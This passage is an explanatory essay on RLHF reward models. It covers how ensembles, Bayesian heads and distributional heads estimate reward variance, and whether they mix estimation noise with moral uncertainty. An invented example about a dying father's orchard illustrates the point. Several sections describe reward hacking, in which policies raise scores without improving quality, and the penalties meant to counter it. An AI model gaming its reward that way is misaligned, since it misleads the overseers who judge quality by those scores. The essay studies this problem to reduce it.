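# Keeping estimation noise apart from moral uncertainty in learned reward models

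## Reward models, moral uncertainty and the question of one variance

A reward model is a program that learns from human judgements to give each output of an AI system a numerical score, with higher scores for outputs that people would judge to be better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

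The score is only an estimate, so many methods attach a variance to it, a measure of how widely the true value might scatter around the estimate. That variance can include two kinds of doubt. The first is statistical, because the reward model may have had too few comparisons, or too careless ones, to score a reply well. The second is moral uncertainty, which has its own literature in moral philosophy. The people in charge may know all the facts about a reply and still be unsure whether it is good, because they are unsure whether, say, a kind lie is better than a painful truth. It is an open question whether adding the two into one variance is a mistake.

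### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. This is far easier than writing a good answer or giving a bad one an absolute score. The rater may have a scale running from "A much better" to "B much better", but according to the online textbook RLHF Book, the most common practice is to keep only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly.

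To turn choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives it in two steps. Each answer has a hidden positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number at all, the formula becomes

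P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Rearranging gives the form that matters most later:

log [P / (1 − P)] = r(A) − r(B).

The gap between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 6 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

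The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and training makes a larger correction. Developers typically train on the data only once because further passes tend to fit the quirks of the sample.

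According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, that single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface on the screen. When raters split evenly between two answers, they push the gap in reward towards zero, whether they find the answers equally good, click carelessly or hold opposed views.

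### From a reward to a policy

The system in training goes by the name of the policy. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high scores become more probable. A frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the reference model, acts as an anchor. The full objective is

average reward − β × (KL divergence of the policy from the reference model),

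where the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution: the best policy takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

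If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the better-scoring answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. A one-point error in the reward model changes the odds by the same factor, and optimisation favours answers whose scores are too high. The result is reward hacking, in which scores rise without any improvement in quality.

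Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty methods, that conventional reward models output a single number with no measure of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues propose replacing that number with a probability distribution over the reward of each answer, and deriving from it a cautious score for the policy to maximise. One way to obtain such a distribution is to train several reward models and measure how much they differ. If the distribution's variance does not separate the sources of uncertainty, it is a *pooled variance*.

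### Noise, disagreement and doubt about values

*Estimation noise* is error in an estimated reward that comes from limited data, inconsistent labels or chance in training. A reward model trained on only three comparisons of limericks may score the next limerick a point or two too high. Limited data gets most of the attention. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, for example, addresses the uncertainty that remains after training on a finite set of comparisons from the vast domain of natural language.

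*Rater noise*, one contributor to estimation noise, is variation in one person's answers to the same question that reflects no change in what that person values. For example, a tired rater might pick reply A on Monday and reply B on Thursday. This noise can be substantial. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases, not far from chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator gave the same neutral AI reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

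Repeats of this kind reveal inconsistency but not its cause, since a rater can change their mind in three days. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes another annotator who gave 63 and then 85 to a reply that agreed with a moral verdict on people who lead insurrections. The paper interprets this person as engaged with the question but not yet settled on a view. The rate of inconsistent repeats can therefore overstate rater noise in the strict sense.

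*Persistent disagreement* is the difference between people's judgements that remains when each person answers again, as when one rater always picks the gentle falsehood and another always picks the blunt truth. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) define it formally. In their model each person has a stable type, and each type has an average leaning on a given question, from −1 (always one answer) to +1 (always the other). Persistent disagreement is the variance of that leaning across people. It is zero if everybody has the same leaning, however erratic their individual answers, and it reaches one if half the raters always choose one answer and half always choose the other. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that every persistent disagreement is a meaningful difference of values.

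*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about what is valuable or right that would remain if all other facts were known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes it from uncertainty about morally relevant empirical facts. The essay *Value uncertainty* gives how likely a nuclear war is to cause human extinction as an example of an empirical question, and whether the wellbeing of future generations matters morally as an example of a moral one. Moral uncertainty is the decision-maker's own uncertainty, so it differs from disagreement among raters. Two raters can disagree without either being in doubt, and a careful developer can remain unsure about a reply even when the whole panel agrees on it.

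The line between empirical and moral uncertainty is less clear for people who think there are no moral facts apart from what somebody values. *Value uncertainty* proposes that they speak of uncertainty about values. One variety is uncertainty about what a person values now, given that several sets of values would explain the same behaviour. That looks like a curve-fitting problem, which more observation could ease. Another variety, about what a person would value after some ideal process of learning and reflection, is much harder to settle by collecting more choices. On this view, moral uncertainty remains mainly in that idealised form, and some of what a moral realist would call moral uncertainty counts as empirical.

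*Credence* is degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone torn evenly between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing has a credence of 0.5 in each. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes a way to train agents that are unsure which moral theory is right. Its credences belong to the agent or its designer and add up to 1 across the theories.

*Choiceworthiness* is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. A theory that counts only lives saved rates rescuing five people as more choiceworthy than rescuing one. The 2020 proposal replaces the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning with several choiceworthiness functions, one for each theory, and the agent must find a compromise among them. Some theories supply no numbers. Kantian ethics, for example, sorts acts into those that satisfy a principle and those that violate it, and does not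 rate murder as ten times as wrong as lying.

### Responses P, N and M

An invented example separates estimation noise from moral uncertainty. A woman tells a chatbot that her dying father has asked whether the orchard will stay in the family. She has already sold it, and she asks what to tell him. The developer has a credence of one half in a welfare theory, in which only the comfort and distress of the people involved matter, and one half in an honesty theory, in which deceiving someone is a serious wrong in itself. For now, the example assumes that the two theories' scores for a reply are on a common scale. That is a large assumption, since it is far from obvious that a point is worth the same under both.

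- Response P (plain) suggests a short, truthful answer and a turn to shared memories. It scores 5 under both theories, and nobody doubts it.
- Response N (noisy) offers a poem about the orchard that says nothing untrue. The reward model has met few such poems. The poem is either touching, in which case both theories score it 8, or clumsy, in which case both score it 4, and the chances are equal.
- Response M (morally contested) assures the father that the orchard will stay in the family. Its effects are known exactly. It scores 8 under the welfare theory and 4 under the honesty theory.

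Whether the poem is any good has no bearing on which theory is right, so there are four equally likely cases.

| | Welfare theory, poem touching | Welfare theory, poem clumsy | Honesty theory, poem touching | Honesty theory, poem clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| N | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| M | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

N and M have the same mean, ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6, and the same variance, ½ × (8 − 6)² + ½ × (4 − 6)² = 4. Their pooled distributions are identical, because each response has a score of 8 with probability one half and 4 with probability one half. The worst case and every percentile are therefore the same too. A rule that uses only the pooled distribution of each response must give N and M the same score, whether it takes the mean, takes the minimum, or subtracts something for variance.

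In the table, N and M differ in how their scores line up with the theories. A standard identity splits any variance into the average variance within each theory plus the variance between the theories' means. For N, the variance within each theory is 4 and both means are 6, so the split is 4 + 0. For M, there is no variance within either theory and the means are 8 and 4, so the split is 0 + 4. Further ratings of orchard poems would eventually show N to be an 8 or a 4. No number of ratings would change M's two scores, because they are already exact; only the developer's credence in the two theories could still change.

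There is a respectable case that no sound decision rule needs to tell N and M apart. One axiom behind expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, is stochasticism, the principle that which options are permissible depends only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If an outcome is just a score, N and M are the same gamble. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows an outcome to include the act itself, in which case a clumsy poem and a deception need not be the same outcome even if both score 4. Philosophers also disagree about whether a decision can treat "the honesty theory is true" as a possibility with a probability, like "the poem is clumsy". Some hold that a person's beliefs about basic moral principles have no bearing on what they ought to do. Others would weigh the theories by credence or model a bargain between them.

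A pooled variance of 4 is the same whether the split between estimation noise and moral uncertainty is 4 + 0 or 0 + 4, so a rule that needed to distinguish them would have to get that information elsewhere. The possible sources are the way the reward model arrives at its variance, the raters' choices, and the developer's separate judgement about morality. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the unsettled questions about preference data.

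## Where the variance of a learned reward comes from

The identity that splits N's variance into 4 + 0 and M's into 0 + 4 is the law of total variance. Write R for the reward of a response and T for the moral theory that is correct. Then

Var(R) = E[Var(R | T)] + Var(E[R | T]).

The first term is the average of the variance under each theory, weighted by credence. The second term is the variance between the theories' mean scores. With two theories, credences p and 1 − p, and means m₁ and m₂, the second term equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)².

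For M, that is ½ × ½ × (8 − 4)² = 4. N and M each have only one kind of variance, but most real responses would have some of both. If M's effects on the father were also a little uncertain, adding a variance of 1 under each theory, M's total variance would be 1 + 4 = 5.

The second term depends on the developer's credences, which preference data do not contain. If the developer had a credence of 0.9 in the welfare theory, M's second term would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 16 = 1.44, even if every rating stayed the same.

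The law also holds if T is something other than a moral theory, such as the rater or the reward model's parameter settings. The estimators in use split the variance in one of these two ways or not at all, and none of them takes a credence in a moral theory as an input.

### Ensembles that differ only by chance

The simplest estimator trains the same reward model several times on one set of comparisons, with a different random seed each time. The seed fixes things like the order of the data and the starting values of new parameters. Each trained model scores the answer, and the variance of those scores is the measure of uncertainty.

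Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The ten gave widely different scores to a short factual answer about who created Superman. The researchers also tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of the ten scores for the preferred answer ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2 points.

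Much of this variance is harmless. Comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards, so one model can score both answers to a prompt 2 points higher than another model and still have the same preferences. Banerjee and colleagues removed such shifts by measuring the variance of the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers.

| Prompts | Mean variance of the preferred answer's score | Mean variance of the gap |
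|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The gap between the two answers' scores has far less variance than it would if their errors were independent and equally large, which would give it twice the variance of a single score. On reasoning prompts the gap has almost no variance, so most of the spread there is a shift common to both answers. *RewardUQ* addresses the same problem by adding a term to the training loss that pulls scores towards zero. Without such a term, the variance of a single response's score can look like serious doubt even when the models agree on which answer is better in every pair.

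The rest of the gap is estimation noise. It reflects chance in training and, indirectly, limited data, because scores that the data barely constrain can vary from one seed to the next. Some developers also train each model on a different random resample of the comparisons, so that the gap reflects more of the error from limited data.

An ensemble of this kind can miss a moral split. Suppose a large panel compares M with P, and half the raters judge by the welfare theory and half by the honesty theory. The welfare raters choose M, which they score 8 to P's 5, while the honesty raters choose P, which they score 5 to M's 4. The pooled vote is even, so every member of the ensemble learns to give M and P the same reward. The variance of the gap across members is then close to zero, although the variance between the theories is 4. More votes would make the members agree even more closely on this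 compromise score.

The opposite error is to combine both kinds of doubt in one number. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) describe a training algorithm that needs a variance for every answer, which they obtain in two ways. The first is to take the variance across ten reward models. The second is to instruct a language model to represent a diverse population and return an interval of scores for a text's aesthetic value, wider where people would disagree more. They convert an interval from a to b into a variance of (b − a)²/12, so a range from 40 to 60 gives about 33. The first variance measures estimation noise and the second is a guess about differences of taste, but the algorithm treats them identically.

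### Bayesian output layers

Training ten full reward models takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* compares four estimators that need less, and three of them are still ensembles. The first puts 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model. The second trains eight sets of low-rank adapters, small additions to a model's weights. The third scores each answer under 20 random masks, each blanking out part of the network's last internal representation. All three return the standard deviation of the scores. Since their members learn from the same pooled votes, they can miss a moral split for the same reason as an ensemble of full models.

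The fourth is a Bayesian linear head. A frozen language model turns each answer into a list of features, z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Instead of settling on one set of weights, the method keeps a bell-shaped distribution over all the weights that fit the data reasonably well. The variance of an answer's reward is then

zᵀH⁻¹z, with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected answers, the sum runs over all comparisons, and λ sets how tightly the weights are held near zero before any data arrive. H grows in the directions in which the compared answers differ. An answer whose features lie in a direction that few comparisons cover, such as a poem about an orchard, gets a large variance. For example, with one feature, λ = 1 and a feature gap of 1 in every comparison, an answer with z = 1 has a variance of 1/4 after 3 comparisons and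 1/100 after 99.

This formula doesn't use the raters' verdicts. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of z⁺ − z⁻ but leaves the product unchanged, so a unanimous panel and an evenly divided one produce the same variance. *RewardUQ* uses this simplified formula to save computation. The full version gives each comparison a weight, which is 0.25 when the two predicted rewards are equal and about 0.10 when they are 2 points apart. An evenly split comparison therefore lowers the variance more than a lopsided one does, so a dispute between raters can lower the variance of the head's score. This is sound statistics for estimating the head's weights, and it makes the estimator a fairly pure measure of limited data.

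*RewardUQ* trained these estimators on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested them on RewardBench. When the two answers' confidence intervals do not overlap, its main measure rewards a correct prediction and penalises a wrong one. The Bayesian head came first in most settings but fell behind the 20-network ensemble on one dataset. Results depended most on the size of the starting model and whether it had already been tuned as a reward model. Because the test checks each prediction against one recorded choice per pair, it can reveal unjustified confidence but cannot show whether a wide interval reflects too little data or disagreement among raters.

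### Heads that predict a mean and a variance

A different design trains the network to output the spread itself. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It may be who the rater is, which instructions the rater had, or a passing error of judgement. Their network takes in ordinary comparisons and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The predicted probability that A beats B is

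Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid.

A network can learn about spread from choices alone when one answer is compared with many others. With the divided panel, M beats every undisputed answer that scores below 4, loses to every one above 8, and wins half the time against anything in between. A single score with fixed noise fits this constant win rate in the middle badly, and a wide distribution fits it better. Unlimited data would not remove this spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues say explicitly that they are not modelling uncertainty from limited data.

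They tested the idea on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. From the fitted distributions they calculated r², the share of the variance in scores that the answers account for. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. Pooling the two standards thus raised the unexplained share to 47%, from 11% for helpfulness and 23% for harmlessness. The network had no access to the labels that marked which standard applied.

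That is good evidence that such a head can detect a real conflict of standards. The size of the number is harder to interpret, because a second version of the head, which predicts probabilities for a row of fixed score values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three datasets. On the first dataset, it left 37% unexplained, compared with 11% for the first version. The predicted variance also mixes its sources by design. Random rater errors, such as careless clicks, count as hidden context just as differences in values do, so both raise σ.

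A further difficulty is that comparisons alone cannot determine the mean or the spread σ, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Adding a constant to every mean changes no predicted choice, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, if two answers have means of 6 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 0, the first should win with probability Φ(1/2), about 69%. Doubling these values to means of 12 and 10 and standard deviations of 4 and 0 gives the same probability, but raises the first answer's variance from 4 to 16. The multiplier cancels in the r² of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which is a ratio, but not in an absolute variance.

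The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to add two coarse labels per answer, saying whether its quality reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores of the two probabilities, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 8, and an answer reaches the first with probability 84% and the second with probability 16%. The normal scores are about 1 and −1, so σ = (8 − 4)/2 = 2 and μ = 4 + 2 = 6. The mean of 6 and variance of 4 match those of both N and M. The anchors therefore determine the total variance but not how much of it comes from each source.

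Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets that record split votes. When trained on HelpSteer3 from one three-billion-parameter starting model, an ordinary reward model reached 79.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a mean-and-variance model without anchors reached 78.7%, and the anchored versions reached 79.9% to 83.8%. The learned means and spreads were strongly correlated without anchors, and the anchors weakened this correlation. Part of the accuracy gain may come from extra supervision, because the anchor labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge. The proof assumes that these labels vary with the same spread that drives the raters' votes, but in the experiments a single external score determined both labels for each answer. The learned spread may therefore partly reflect how hard that score is to predict.

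### Repeated ratings and full distributions

The most direct way to measure spread is to ask several people to rate the same answer and take the variance of their ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) analyses a dataset of such ratings, which score helpfulness from 0 to 4. The highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart for 43.49% of the answers, and 24.34% had both low and high ratings. In a second dataset, of pairwise judgements, raters took opposite sides on 45.64% of the pairs when judging overall quality, but were fully consistent on 87.11% when judging harmlessness.

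The variance of ratings taken directly from a panel of people includes no randomness from training, because no reward model is involved. It mixes rater noise with persistent disagreement, and separating the two requires each person to answer more than once. It also weights each moral view by the share of the panel that holds it, which may differ from the developer's credence in that view.

Wang and colleagues then asked whether a reward model could predict the whole distribution of ratings, including distributions with two peaks, which a mean and a variance cannot describe. Like an image generator, their model starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step, but it produces a set of scores instead of a picture. A frozen language model's representation of the answer guides this process. Repeating it 32 times gives samples from which a developer can calculate a mean, a variance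 or a percentile.

They compared the samples with the human ratings using the Wasserstein distance, the average number of rating points by which one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. For helpfulness, the model's distance was 0.804, against 1.030 for a baseline that predicts the same overall mix of ratings for every answer, so the model had learned something about individual answers. For correctness, the model also did better on this measure, 0.846 against 1.019, but the baseline was slightly better on two other measures of distance.

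The model's samples also formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed. This happened for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings lay within one point of each other, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Clusters were therefore common even for fairly uncontroversial answers. The percentages were almost the same for correctness (37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%), which is largely a factual matter. Two peaks are thus weak evidence of a difference in values. N and M are examples, since each has one peak at 4 and another at 8.

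### The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty in another way. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the data that more data cannot remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. *RewardUQ* gives the standard derivation, which applies the law of total variance to a rater's choice, conditioning on the reward model's parameters instead of the moral theory. The variance in predictions across parameter settings is epistemic, and the variance of the choice within each setting, averaged over settings, is aleatoric.

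Suppose a choice between N and P is coded as 1 or 0, and two reward models are equally plausible. One predicts that 95% of raters will pick the poem, and the other predicts 5%. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.2025 is epistemic and 0.0475 is aleatoric. For M against P with the divided panel, every plausible model predicts 50%, so the total variance is again 0.25, but all of it is aleatoric.

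The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does not match the distinction between estimation noise and moral uncertainty. Raters who click at random also produce an even vote, and the resulting variance is aleatoric. But the error their carelessness adds to the estimated reward averages out over many labels, so it belongs with estimation noise. Moral uncertainty can also exist when raters agree. If every rater chose M, both the epistemic and aleatoric terms would be close to zero, whatever the developer's credences.

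The epistemic term in the formula covers only ignorance about which parameters best predict the labels. Moral uncertainty may well be epistemic in the ordinary sense of the word. If there is a fact about whether the kind lie is wrong, the developer does not know it. But collecting a million more choices between M and P would mainly show, with great precision, how raters choose. It need not reduce the doubt about which raters are right, unless the developer has some reason to treat their votes as evidence.

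Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to keep apart even in the field that uses these labels. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model, URM, that learns from numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. URM predicts a mean and a variance for each attribute, and the sum of the variances is its measure of aleatoric uncertainty. An ensemble of three such models, URME, measures epistemic uncertainty by the largest gap between their scores. The paper tests both measures by comparing unfamiliar multiplication problems, such as 233 × 6124, with ordinary exchanges from the training data. The gap between models was larger on the multiplication problems, as it should be. The supposedly aleatoric variance was also larger, although a product has one right answer that doesn't depend on human preferences. The test was small, with three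 examples of each sort listed, but it suggests that a predicted variance also reflects epistemic uncertainty.

The meaning of that variance can even depend on which training loss is used. Lou and colleagues tried maximum likelihood, which makes the observed ratings as probable as possible and so pushes the variance towards the scatter of the ratings. They also tried a loss that draws a score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. The expected penalty is (μ − rating)² + σ², where μ and σ² are the predicted mean and variance, so a smaller σ always lowers it, however much people disagree. In practice σ fell to about 0.01, and the researchers interpret what was left as a sign of how familiar the input was to the model. They used the maximum-likelihood version for their work on uncertainty, though the other was more accurate on RewardBench.

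### Pooling also changes the mean

So far the two sources have been mixed only in the variance, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that hidden differences between raters can also distort the reward itself. They show that standard preference learning, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, learns rewards that rank answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the others. This long-established voting rule, like others, ignores how much each voter cares.

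To see what can go wrong, suppose the panel in the running example is again half welfare raters and half honesty raters, with no careless choices. The poem is either touching or clumsy, and everyone who reads it can tell which. If it is touching, M ties with it among the welfare raters and loses to it among the honesty raters, so M's win rate against the poem is 25%. M's win rate against P is 50%, so its average is 37.5%. The other entries are calculated the same way.

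| Average win rate against the other two | Poem touching | Poem clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 25% | 75% |
| N | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| M | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The reward model's ranking of M and P depends on the quality of a third reply, the poem. If the poem is touching, the model ranks M above P, in line with their means across the two theories, which are 6 for M and 5 for P. If the poem is clumsy, the model ranks P above M, even though M and P are unchanged.

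The effect can be large. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each option has a number a between 0 and 1. Options with a below 0.8 are worth a. The rest are contested, meaning that a hidden coin toss makes them worth either 2a or nothing, so their mean is still a. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and departed from the means. By the Borda formula, a contested option with a mean of 0.9 wins 50% of its comparisons on average, the same as an uncontested option worth 0.4.

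According to a second theorem, hidden variation does not change the learned ranking from the ranking by mean if the deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. Rater noise might come close to meeting these requirements if people were equally careless about everything. A moral split does not, because it widens the spread of M without changing P. Noise that is worse for some answers than for others also violates the same-distribution requirement, so the theorem does not cleanly separate noise from values.

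Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that learns a single reward function from such comparisons will, in some cases, produce a ranking that differs from the ranking by mean, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings can avoid this problem because ordinary least-squares regression on them converges to the mean, which would be 6 for M. But this works only if a point means the same to a welfare rater as to an honesty rater, as the example assumed.

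## What happens when the variance is used as a penalty

A developer who has a distribution of possible rewards for each answer must still give the policy a single number to maximise. Training the policy to maximise the mean favours answers whose scores are too high by accident, so many methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If the penalty depends only on the pooled distribution, N and M receive the same penalty.

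### A cautious reward

Hahami and colleagues derive the deduction from a game against an imaginary opponent. The developer believes that an answer's reward follows a distribution p. The opponent replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, but must pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { mean of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p) }.

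The opponent's best move is to multiply the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Putting this Q back into the total gives

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the expected value is taken over the original p.

With β = 1, the opponent raises the probability that N scores 4 from 50% to 98.2%. N's mean falls to 4.07 and the divergence term adds 0.60, for a total of 4.67. M's total is also 4.67. P has only one possible reward, so its total stays at 5, which is the highest.

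Three common rules follow from this formula. As β grows, the opponent has less influence and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest possible reward. If p is a normal distribution, r̃ is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β), and for other distributions this variance penalty is an approximation. Both N and M have a mean of 6 and a minimum of 4.

| β | Exact cautious reward of N and M | Mean − variance/(2β) |
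|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| 2 | 5.13 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.35 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.07 | −14.00 |

The ranking therefore depends on β. Under the exact formula, P ranks first when β is below about 1.64, and N and M rank above it when β is higher. In RLHF, the same symbol also denotes the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both to keep things simple, but they note that the two need not be equal.

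The small-β approximation can fall below 4, although neither N nor M can score less than 4. It can also lower M's score when M gets better under one theory and no worse under the other. Suppose M's welfare score rises from 8 to 12 while its honesty score stays at 4. The mean rises to 8 and the variance to 16, so with β = 1 the penalised score falls from 4 to 0. The exact formula does not have this second flaw.

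Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version. They treat "this answer is optimal" as an event whose probability is proportional to exp(r/β), average that probability over the possible rewards, and apply Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior. The result is β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean. It gives N and M scores of about 7.33, so uncertainty raises their scores. They consider this the right way to use an uncertain reward under that probability model when robustness is not a concern, but they recommend the pessimistic version to guard against reward hacking.

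The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging the objective over the possible rewards replaces each reward with its mean, with no bonus or deduction for variance. A deduction therefore needs a further reason, such as aversion to risk or distrust of p, and a reason that applies to N may not apply to M.

### Ensemble rules in practice

With an ensemble, p is the list of scores from its members, and a short list gives a poor estimate of variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71% of its true value, so a deduction that should be 2 could easily be 0.6 or 3.4.

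Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared several ways of combining the scores. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, their picks differed more than half the time.

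The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores by taking the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation, or the minimum. Ensembles generally did better than single models, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. The minimum did worse than the other rules. No rule eliminated reward hacking, because the members shared some errors. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long.

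Evidence is mixed on whether a deduction improves on the plain ensemble mean. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting by the minimum score or with an uncertainty penalty each gave a correct answer for 10.8% of problems, against 10.0% for the mean, a difference of one problem. The model writing the answers was weak and most problems had no correct candidate, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also cite earlier experiments in which cautious rules substantially reduced reward hacking, particularly with noisy labels.

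### Why noise needs a correction even without risk aversion

Suppose the true values of possible outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds independent normal noise that also has variance 1. The scores then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 16 outputs has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Half the variance in scores is noise, so that output's expected true value is half its expected score, or 1.25.

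The noise averages zero over all outputs, but picking the top score favours outputs whose noise happens to be positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which does not depend on disliking risk. Even if three options are all worth zero, the highest of three estimates with errors of standard deviation 1 will be 0.85 on average.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect without explicitly choosing among 16 outputs. If training multiplies each output's probability by exp(score/β), the average score in this example rises by 2/β but the average true value rises by only 1/β, so half the apparent improvement is again not real.

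The remedy is to shrink each score towards what was expected before scoring:

corrected score = prior mean + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (score − prior mean),

where τ² is the variance of true values and σ² is the variance of the noise. Here the factor in brackets is ½, so the top score of 2.50 becomes 1.25, which is right on average.

Shrinkage moves uncertain scores toward the prior mean, while a variance penalty lowers them all, including those that are probably too low already. Suppose the prior mean is 5, and τ² and σ² are both 4. Shrinkage turns a score of 8 into 6.5 and a score of 2 into 3.5, because an unusually low score is also likely to be partly bad luck. The variance penalty with β = 1 takes 2 points off both, leaving 6 and 0. If all answers are equally noisy, neither method changes their ranking.

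If the developer's beliefs about N are sound, they don't need to shrink its estimate further. Those beliefs already give the poem's true value an even chance of being 8 or 4, so the mean of 6 stays right on average even after N wins a contest. Deducting more would count the same doubt twice, unless the developer is averse to risk or distrusts the probabilities.

It is often reasonable to distrust the prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. Training also moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare when the developer formed the prior. A variance penalty can then act as a rough safety margin, although its size comes from β rather than any estimate of how wrong the prior is.

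### When the credences are wrong

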